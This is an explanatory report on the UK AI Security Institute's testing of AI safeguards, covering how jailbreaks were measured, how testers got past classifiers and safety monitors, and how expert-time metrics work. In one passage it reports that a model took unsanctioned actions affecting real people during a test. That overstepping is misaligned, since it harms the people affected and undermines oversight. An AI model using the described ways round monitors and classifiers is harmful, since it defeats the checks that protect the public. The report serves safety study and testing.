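# The UK AI Security Institute's safeguard testing and what it says jailbreak measurements can show

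## What does AISI test, and what did it find in May 2024?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced AI models for risks to national security and public safety. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it on 14 February 2025. In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), Kyle's department said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle added that its work would not change. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet (*Machinery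 of Government changes*, 2026). AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, which matters most for models that have not yet been released. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe it as relying on developers' goodwill.

Much of AISI's work measures capability, such as how well a model can answer biology questions or whether it can break into a computer network. Its safeguard tests measure how hard it is for a user with bad intentions to get at those capabilities. Weak safeguards hardly matter if a model has no dangerous capabilities, but by the spring of 2024 several public models could answer AISI's private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training.

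### Safeguards and jailbreaks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "safeguard" to mean a technical measure that stops users getting harmful information or actions from an AI system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes the common kinds. The oldest is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Developers can also add classifiers, which are separate models that screen the user's input or the model's reply before it is sent, and flag or block anything harmful. They can also look for malicious users and ban their accounts.

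These defences fail in different ways, so it matters which of them a test covers. A user who gets past the model's refusal training may still be blocked by a classifier that checks the answer before it is shown. Someone who gets past both may still lose their account after the company reviews its logs. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by what they protect. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the system at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other defences working as new attacks appear.

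A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Many of the jailbreaks that circulate online are one-off successes that get a single offensive or forbidden reply from a model. AISI worries more about universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests to the same system. In his conference talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Xander Davies explains that a harmful project of any size takes many exchanges with a model, so a person attempting one needs a method that keeps working from question to question and keeps producing accurate answers.

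### How the test worked

AISI ran its first published safeguard test in April 2024, when it had a little over 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). It published the results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* on 20 May 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul. The exercise covered five language models from major developers, all already in public use. AISI referred to them publicly as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow instead of naming them, but gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model. Besides safeguards, the exercise covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, and the ability to carry out tasks without supervision.

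The safeguards part began with two sets of harmful questions. One came from HarmBench, a public benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024 so that researchers could test different attacks and defences on the same requests. AISI wrote the other set itself and kept it private. The public set lets outsiders compare AISI's results with other people's, but a developer can train a model to refuse the published requests, which makes the model look safer than it is. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, raised this kind of gaming in a critique of AI testing published three days before AISI's results, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Private questions are much harder to train against. AISI also chose private questions that asked for information with little innocent use, so refusing them makes a model almost no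 less useful.

AISI then put the questions to the models in two ways, directly and with a jailbreak. Its own staff had developed a different jailbreak for each model. AISI described these attacks as relatively basic and restricted them to ordinary queries through the developers' programming interfaces, without special access to the models' inner workings.

An attack tuned on a particular list of questions may work only on that list. AISI therefore tuned each attack on a small set of questions and measured its success on others it had held back, which is a standard precaution in machine learning. A high score on the held-back questions means that the attack also works on requests it was not tuned on, so the test goes some way towards showing whether a jailbreak is universal.

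A grader then has to decide whether each reply counts as compliance. Checking for refusals isn't enough, because a model can stop refusing and still say nothing useful. Souly and colleagues addressed this problem earlier in 2024 in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. An "empty" jailbreak gets the model to answer, but only with vague or useless material, so researchers who count every non-refusal as a success will overrate it. The StrongREJECT grader is a language model that reads the request and the reply, judges whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and convincing it is. AISI based its own automated grader on this work and also had human experts grade replies, but it did not publish how often the two agreed on compliance. It did report agreement for a different automated grader, used in the chemistry and biology part of the same exercise. That grader and the human graders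 agreed well on which answers were correct, but noticeably less well on which were partly complete.

AISI reported the share of questions on which the model complied at the first attempt. It also asked each question five times using the same attack and reported compliance based on the most compliant of the five replies.

AISI's last step was to test whether the attack made the models' answers less accurate. An attack might confuse a model enough that it complies but gets everything wrong, in which case the harm would be smaller than the compliance rate suggests. AISI could not check this directly because neither set of harmful questions came with correct answers that it could report against. Instead, it used a separate private set of harmless questions on subjects close to those of the private harmful set, and measured how often the models answered them correctly before and after applying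 the attack. If the attack did not make the harmless answers less accurate, it probably did not make the harmful ones less accurate either.

### What AISI found

When AISI asked openly harmful questions without using a jailbreak, most of the models answered relatively few. The exception was Green, which answered up to 28% of the private set. Its developer's refusal training had missed large parts of what it should have covered, which is a different problem from a model that refuses a question at first but answers it when attacked.

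The models complied much more often under attack. Every model AISI attacked complied at least once in five tries on almost every question, in both the public and private sets. AISI saw no substantial fall in accuracy on the harmless questions, and concluded that the models may supply correct information as well as compliant answers. It was right to be tentative, because the check shows only that the attacks did not make the models less capable in general. A model could still give poorer answers to the harmful questions.

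The single-attempt rates show more variation between models. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* gives them for the private questions, as ranges across the models:

| Condition, private questions | Share answered |
|---|---|
| No attack | 8% to 28% |
| Attack, one attempt | 56% to 100% |
| Attack, best of five attempts | close to 100% |

For at least one model, a single try with a basic attack failed on more than four questions in ten, yet five tries were enough to succeed on almost all the questions. Best-of-five scores are common in this field and easy to misread. Suppose an attack works 56% of the time on a given question, the bottom of the range for one attempt, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that all five tries fail is 0.44⁵, or about 0.016, so at least one succeeds a little over 98% of the time. In general, a success rate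 of *p* per try becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ over five tries.

Real attempts need not behave like this. A model that always answered 56% of the questions and always refused the other 44% would also have a single-attempt rate of 56%, but five attempts would get an attacker no further than one. AISI's near-total rates over five attempts show that failed attacks had mostly failed by chance, and that asking again was enough. For a defender, this is arguably the more worrying of the two results, since asking again takes almost no effort.

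Best-of-five scoring raises low rates as well as high ones. A model that answers a harmful question 8% of the time would answer it at least once in five tries about 34% of the time, again assuming the tries are independent. Rates with and without an attack are therefore comparable only if both come from the same number of tries. The method also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly marks 2% of refusals as compliant, taking the most compliant of five replies raises that error rate to nearly 10%. Such errors hardly matter when true rates are this close to 100%, but they would matter a lot for a model that refused almost everything.

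AISI wrote in its summary that "all tested LLMs remain highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", but its safeguards results cover only Red, Purple, Blue and Green, four of the five models in the exercise. AISI gave no reason for leaving out Yellow. It did say that it focused on the most capable models for some problems, which may explain the omission, since Yellow gave more incomplete answers than the others in chemistry and biology.

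Cybersecurity Dive reported that the safeguards of five models were ineffective, while Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* and Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* correctly counted four. Those two articles give different rates. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the models complied in 90% to 100% of cases over five attempts, and Engadget reported that they responded to 98% to 100% of harmful questions under attack. The difference matters little, and probably arose because the articles drew on different parts of the same chart, which covered two question sets.

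### What the design left out

AISI tested whether models refuse harmful requests as they were trained to. It introduced the test by describing how developers train models to avoid harmful outputs, and it listed "other layers of safeguards" among the things it still meant to study. The results therefore can't show how well a system with strong classifiers around the model would have held up, or what difference account bans would have made. A company watching its users might notice someone putting a long list of plainly harmful questions to a model, five times each, and cut them off halfway through. A compliance rate doesn't account for that possibility.

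AISI also did not measure how much skill an attacker needs. Its own researchers developed the attacks and judged them to be "basic". Compliance rates do not measure how long an attack took to find. A jailbreak that is hard to discover may also be easy to copy once someone has posted it. AISI acknowledged this gap and said it was working on ways to measure how plausible it was that users would find and use particular attacks.

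The gap between compliance and actual harm is even larger. AISI asked models separate questions, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to complete a long series of steps, notice which of the model's answers were wrong, and do the physical work. AISI planned further tests of how jailbreaks affect longer tasks. In a caption in its later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it warned that compliance may be a poor guide to risk because it does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute went further, arguing that tests of this kind cannot establish whether a model, or a product built on it, is safe in real-world conditions. AISI itself wrote that its work gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe".

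Some of these gaps make the results look too alarming, because a real attacker might have met defences that AISI did not test or failed to make use of the answers. Others make them look too mild, because AISI used one simple attack per model and a more determined attacker could have tried several. The lowest single-attempt rate, 56%, is best read as a minimum for how vulnerable that model was. It is also weak evidence that the model was the strongest of the four, since each model faced a different attack and the low rate may only mean that its attack was weaker.

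The test established that simple attacks could overcome the trained refusals of the models on sale in spring 2024, even on questions that nobody had tuned the attacks to fit. That finding is fairly narrow and hard to dispute. But the best-of-five compliance rate was already too close to its maximum to be useful for comparisons. When every model scores close to 100%, the rate cannot show whether one developer's defences are somewhat better than another's, or whether next year's are better than this year's. AISI later moved from compliance rates to expert time, the hours that a skilled red-teamer (a tester who attacks a system as an adversary would) needs to find a universal jailbreak.

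## What did the 2025 testing with Anthropic and OpenAI involve, and what did it change?

In May 2024 AISI attacked publicly available models through interfaces open to any developer. By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were giving it unreleased safeguards to test and changing them in response to what it found. Both companies published accounts of this work on 12 September 2025, Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. AISI's own account, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is only a few paragraphs long. AISI says there that the work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers secure their systems. It refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest, so nearly all the public detail comes from the companies whose products it was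 testing.

The two accounts also cover the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, and the two institutes' results are easy to confuse. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The flaws could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then found a way past those protections, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

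The user was the victim of CAISI's attack, not the attacker as in a jailbreak, so that 50% is not a jailbreak rate and isn't comparable with AISI's compliance rates.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's account focuses on its Constitutional Classifiers, which it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. AISI and CAISI each tested several versions, including early ones, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. They found weaknesses both before and after Anthropic deployed the safeguards.

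Anthropic gave the testers far more access than a customer gets, including prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. Anthropic also supplied helpful-only models, which have refusals removed, and these let the testers score harmful answers more precisely. In 2024 AISI had to rely on harmless questions to estimate whether a jailbreak made a model's answers worse. With a helpful-only model, testers can compare its answers with the jailbroken ones.

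Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards, the vulnerabilities it already knew about, and its detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests. It let the testers see the classifiers' scores during testing, which probably saved them a lot of time. Such a classifier typically gives each text a number for how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and an attacker's first attempt scores 0.98 and the second 0.70. An ordinary user would see only that both requests were blocked, but a tester who sees the scores knows the second came closer to working and can build on it.

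Anthropic describes five kinds of finding, and its responses varied:

| What the testers achieved | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Got past early classifiers without any detection | Patched the weaknesses |
| Found a universal jailbreak that its standard detection missed | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness |
| Got disguised harmful requests past the classifiers | Improved detection of disguised content |
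| Found universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's own defences | Made targeted improvements to its filters |
| Built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards in September 2025 |

The second finding seems to have mattered most. A patch stops one attack, but a small variation may be enough to get round it. Anthropic decided that patching this jailbreak would leave the underlying problem in place, so it changed the design. Its account doesn't describe the new design or report how well later attacks worked against it. The account also credits the findings only to "government red-teamers", so AISI's share of them is unknown.

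### OpenAI's biological safeguards

AISI's work with OpenAI is easier to separate from CAISI's. It began in May 2025 and dealt with safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Red-teamers and biosecurity specialists looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's prototypes. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and AISI attacked them again. This continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI also built special configurations for AISI to test, based on AISI's earlier findings.

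At OpenAI, as at Anthropic, AISI had access to prototypes, helpful-only models and internal policy guidance. OpenAI also let AISI read the chain of thought of its safety monitors, the models that check for misuse. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before answering, so AISI could look for where a monitor's reasoning went wrong, which is potentially more useful than a score. OpenAI turned off selected defences so that AISI could examine parts of the system separately, and it disabled its account-banning system.

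AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, and gave its classifiers extra training. OpenAI also used a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found against its monitors, both to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement. Using one set for both purposes is risky for the same reason that AISI held back questions in 2024. AISI's next round of attacks would have been a better test of the improvement.

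Some of the flaws AISI found were configuration errors that let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Better classifiers would not help much with these errors, because the content bypasses them. AISI found the errors by testing the product from end to end, and its 2024 method would probably have missed them.

According to OpenAI, AISI thought the full moderation system became substantially stronger over these months. Towards the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak that evaded the whole system, and it set off many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI concludes that it would probably detect a malicious user who tried the same thing through its monitoring, and that the user would eventually lose their account.

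This is good evidence that attacks had become harder, but the part about bans is a prediction. OpenAI had switched bans off, so the testing couldn't show whether they would have stopped AISI in time. OpenAI doesn't say how many flags AISI set off, or how many lead to a ban. An attacker with a supply of new accounts might also last longer than one with a single account. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks near the end of the process, although with much more effort.

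### What privileged access does to a result

OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have the tools, information and conditions that it gave AISI, and that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for them to reach. When a tester with design documents and a view of the monitor's reasoning breaks a safeguard, the result shows that a flaw exists, but not that an ordinary attacker would find it or would still have an account by the time they did. If the tester had also turned off some of the defences, the result applies only to those left on. Testers with inside help should also need fewer hours than outsiders, which affects measurements of time, including expert time.

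These advantages are what a developer wants from testing when its goal is to fix the system. If a tester with inside help finds a flaw in a week, the company has a chance to repair it before someone without that help finds it in six months. Failed attacks are also more informative when testers have privileged access. If skilled testers can't break a system even when they know its design, outsiders will probably struggle too, though they are far more numerous and may try things the testers didn't. Anthropic makes a similar point about its public bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. It gets many varied reports through the bounties and relies on specialist teams to find subtler attacks.

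A bigger weakness of the 2025 evidence is that neither company gives a before-and-after score. For a useful comparison, AISI would need to attack an early and a late version of the same safeguards with similar effort, and publish both results. The number of vulnerability reports can't replace this comparison, because a dozen reports might mean that the system had many flaws or that the testers were very thorough. It is also hard to say how much of the improvement was due to AISI, because OpenAI had other testers working on its biological safeguards. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns.

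Both companies also had an obvious interest in describing the partnership as a success, but I see little reason to doubt the main events. Anthropic admits that government testers found universal jailbreaks against its defences more than once, which a company would be unlikely to invent, and the AI Security Institute publicly welcomed both companies' accounts. The accounts are reasonable evidence that the testing led to real repairs, but I wouldn't rely on them to judge how much safer the products became.

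### Who gets access in 2026

This testing depended on the companies' consent. In October 2025, the government was asked in a parliamentary question to assess the effect of making pre-release testing compulsory. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that AISI tests models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, and had tested more than 30 since November 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AISI has since extended its agreements with other companies, announcing a research agreement with Google DeepMind on 11 December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026. The Microsoft partnership includes safeguard testing.

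Outsiders can't easily check how well these arrangements work. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the government does not routinely comment on which models AISI is testing or can use, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers do sometimes disclose AISI's access. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations given access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

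On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life-science work, only to approved US organisations. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test the model before release, although comparable US bodies had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) describes this as the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before its release.

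Anthropic did not publicly explain why it did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI for pre-release testing. The closest it came to a reason was saying in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad, as quoted in Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). That does not fully explain the decision. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also restricted the earlier Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, but AISI was still allowed to test it.

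On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), US officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and one said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The Cabinet Office had already told reporters that AISI was still working closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic".

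Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September. But AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release earlier that month. That testing is hard to reconcile with a policy covering every new frontier model, unless US officials had already finished with Astra.

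For safeguard testing, AISI would mainly lose time. Ticong notes that AISI can still find problems after a release, but too late for the developer to change its safeguards before launch. If a company stopped cooperating altogether, AISI would also lose the classifier scores and design documents, and the company might ban its accounts as it would anyone else's. AISI would then be roughly back to the methods of May 2024 for public models, and might have no access at all to models restricted to approved US partners.

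The dispute revived calls for compulsory testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who wrote that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth". A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would be hard to apply to a model that its developer offers only to American organisations. Compulsion might also be a poor way to get weekly meetings and custom-built test configurations, which depend on engineers who want to help.

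The Trump administration dropped its request within weeks, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the change to lobbying by Narayan. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan confirmed that AISI would keep its early access and said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. But he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Next Web's *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

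On 1 December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which shows that it still has access to OpenAI's leading models. AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so they did not test the safeguards, and it warns that the results don't reflect performance in public use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI also tested Mythos 5 earlier in the year without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its public models. During those tests, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. Disabling safeguards makes sense when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because refusals would hide some of its abilities. But it means that a report of AISI testing a model before release may contain no evidence of how hard that model is to jailbreak.

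## How hard are current safeguards to break, and how does AISI measure it?

AISI's fullest published evidence on how hard safeguards are to break is in the safeguards chapter of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released on 18 December 2025. The chapter mostly measures difficulty by the number of hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Unlike compliance rates, hours have no upper limit, so they can still distinguish a weak system from a strong one.

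The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives two versions of its rule for when the search for a jailbreak ends. When it compares an older model with a newer one, the search ends once an attack gets the model to comply at a high rate with requests it should refuse. When it compares developers and subject areas, the answers must also be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The second version is stricter because it excludes "empty" jailbreaks, in which the model complies but its answers are much less accurate. AISI describes all its universal jailbreaks as meeting the stricter standard, so the two versions may differ only in wording.

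AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. One success is enough to show that a system can be broken, however many hours it took. The result applies only to the versions AISI tested, some of which had different safeguards from the public product.

### What the hours show

AISI's best-known comparison involves two leading models released six months apart. For the older one, a red-teamer needed 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both attacks worked about equally well. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

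It attributes the change to extra layers of defence, including better safety training and classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen, and to companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster.

Both tests covered only biological misuse, which AISI describes as one of the most heavily defended areas. The UK government's press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, omits this and says the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours "between model generations", a roughly 40-fold improvement. That comparison is based on two models, and AISI doesn't say that the same company made both, though a reader would naturally take it as a general trend. AISI also warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures. The press release does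 acknowledge that protection varies between companies.

The time needed to jailbreak a model varies widely. AISI's report charts the variation, and Davies gave approximate figures in his talk, posted on 1 December 2025. His team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some recent models and about five hours to jailbreak others. On a single model, biological requests took about five hours and other harmful requests about 10 minutes. Because safeguards vary this much by type of request, a company's strong published results for a new model may be accurate even if people post its offensive replies online soon afterwards.

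Companies often build their extra classifiers for one kind of misuse, and these do little against other kinds. Some subjects are also easier to defend because they have fewer innocent uses, so a developer can block more requests without annoying legitimate users. Even within a well-defended subject, AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, are harder still to protect. Users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate classifiers, and the developer can't patch copies people have already downloaded. According to a summary published with Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. One possible defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this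 worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training might undo it.

Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a dangerous ability becomes available without effective safeguards after a few months, even strong safeguards on closed models can only delay misuse of that ability. AISI accepts this but argues that the delay is valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare.

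### Capability and investment

When Davies began this work, some people expected greater intelligence alone to make models harder to jailbreak, since a smarter model might recognise what an attacker was doing. AISI tested this with data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company, in which people attacked models in various situations. It compared each model's resistance to a selection of those attacks with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions.

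Capability and robustness were only weakly related. The R² was 0.097, so a straight-line relationship with capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies describes more capable models as slightly more robust, but the trend is far smaller than the 40-fold difference in expert time. A more capable model can be easier to attack if the classifier monitoring it is too weak to interpret everything the model can.

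AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into them. The competition data can't establish this alone because they don't include developers' investment, and they measure how often selected attacks succeed rather than how long a new attack takes to find. Better evidence comes from tests of a single model, where finding an attack took five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for others. The model was equally capable in both tests, so capability can't explain the gap. Extra defences for biology can, though some of the gap may come from biology being easier to defend.

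### How far to trust the hours

Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. The time depends on the attacker as well as the system. Months of work on similar safeguards should make a red-teamer faster, and so should the kind of inside access that OpenAI gave AISI in 2025. AISI doesn't say what access its red-teamers had in each of the timed searches.

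The report also doesn't say how many people searched for jailbreaks, or how many times. It says AISI repeated each task 10 times per model unless a caption says otherwise, but that rule makes sense for automated tests and can hardly apply here, because someone who has found a jailbreak can't search for it again as if they hadn't. The safest assumption is that each reported time comes from one search.

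A single search is weak evidence because its length depends heavily on luck. The following calculation is this reference's own, not AISI's. If a red-teamer has the same chance of success in every minute of a search, search times follow an exponential distribution, in which very short and very long searches are both common. When *u* and *v* are two models' observed times, each divided by that model's true average time, the chance that *u*/*v* is greater than *x* is 1/(1 + *x*). For *x* = 39 that is 1/40, or 2.5%, and the chance that *u*/*v* is below 1/39 is also 2.5%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two models' true average times therefore runs from the observed ratio divided by 39 to the observed ratio multiplied by 39.

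| Comparison | Observed gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older model, biological misuse | 42-fold | 1.1-fold to about 1,600-fold |
| Biological and other requests, one model | 30-fold | 0.8-fold to about 1,200-fold |
| Two developers' models, biological misuse | 10-fold | 0.3-fold to 390-fold |

An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference. On these assumptions, chance alone could explain the 10-fold gap between developers and the 30-fold gap between subjects. The interval for the 42-fold gap barely excludes 1.

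Real searches won't follow this distribution exactly. If red-teamers become more likely to succeed as they learn, the times will vary less and the intervals will be narrower. Differences in skill between red-teamers would widen the intervals.

Another problem with the 42-fold figure is that the 10 minutes and the seven hours don't measure the same kind of search. In the 10-minute case, the red-teamer already knew of a public attack and only had to find it and apply it. If the older model's developer had blocked that attack, the next might have taken 20 minutes or 10 hours. The 42-fold gap could therefore mostly reflect a single attack that the developer hadn't blocked.

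This makes the size of the gap less reliable but its direction more reliable. Whether a known attack works depends mostly on the system and much less on luck. A model that forces an expert to invent a new attack is better defended than one that anyone can break with a published method. AISI also found that some recent models fall to basic, widely available jailbreaks while others take specialists many hours to break, which is credible for the same reason. I trust that ordering much more than any of the multiples.

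More searches would narrow the interval considerably. With five independent searches per model, the factor of 39 falls to about 3.7, and a 42-fold gap between the averages would have an interval of roughly 11-fold to 156-fold. Five seven-hour searches would take about one working week in total. The main obstacle would be finding five red-teamers of similar skill who hadn't told one another what worked.

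Another option is to fix the number of attempts an attacker gets and measure how often the defence holds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for one set of automated attacks on the model without its outer safeguards. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts. The resulting curve shows how quickly the pass rate falls as *n* increases, which is more informative than a single time measurement.

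### Results from 2026

On 30 April 2026, AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that included a test of its safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI reports in the model's system card, its published account of the model's testing, that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert red-teaming. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model carried out tasks over several steps.

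OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check whether the final setup worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the same account from AISI's side. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since changed. OpenAI says its launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external testing, but that doesn't show how long it would take to find a new one.

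The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the jailbreak took "just six hours". Whether that is short depends on the comparison. Safeguards appear to have become slightly worse compared with the seven hours in the *Trends Report*, but to have improved 36-fold compared with the 10 minutes Davies gave for requests outside biology.

Neither comparison shows a trend. The seven-hour test covered biological misuse on a model AISI didn't name, while the GPT-5.5 test covered cyber misuse, with different requests and multi-step tasks. AISI's attackers had probably also improved by 2026. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so safeguards could have improved even if the time to break them stayed at six or seven hours. Even without these differences, one search of six hours and one of seven would be compatible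 with either system being more than 30 times harder to break than the other.

AISI's test of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, shows how much the result depends on how long the testers work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes AISI's statement of its interim findings on the model's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but it couldn't reliably get the model to complete long ones.

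Experts therefore needed a few hours to jailbreak the model if answers to single questions count, and more than two days if it has to finish a long task. The second figure is a lower limit, because AISI hadn't yet succeeded and was still testing when the model came out. AISI warned that the time and effort did not measure Fable 5's relative robustness and were not directly comparable with its other tests. It had worked on a compressed schedule and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

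The choice of definition also affects what a company can claim. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that none of its pre-launch testers, including AISI, had found a universal jailbreak. In the system card, Anthropic reserves the term for attacks that unblock most or all cyber tasks at once, and some of its test tasks require long interactions. AISI's *Trends Report* counts any attack that works across a range of malicious requests. AISI didn't call its Fable 5 jailbreak universal, but an attack that gets a model to answer single questions on several cyber subjects might meet this looser definition.

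The time needed to break a safeguard also depends on who is attacking it. Anthropic ran a public bug bounty on similar safeguards on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates at around 1,000 hours of work, and produced no universal jailbreak. AISI had its partial success on Fable 5 within a few hours. But the bounty's participants had a harder job, because they had to get the model to complete whole tasks, couldn't automate their attacks through a programming interface, and couldn't rewind a conversation after the system blocked them.

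Expert time also doesn't measure what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. In mid-2026 Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreak severity. According to Quartz (2026), it would rate how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broadly it does so, how easily someone could turn it to harmful use, and how easy it is to discover. Expert time mainly reflects ease of discovery. A jailbreak that takes 40 hours to find and unlocks everything may be worse than one that takes 10 minutes and unlocks very little.

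In February 2026 UK AISI showed that software can find universal jailbreaks automatically, even against the best-defended systems, which makes human hours a less reliable measure of effort. A red-teamer may apply far more effort in six hours of directing software than in six hours of typing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Davies's team using an algorithm to do much of the questioning in one attack. To compare such results, AISI would need to report the computing power and number of queries as well as the hours.

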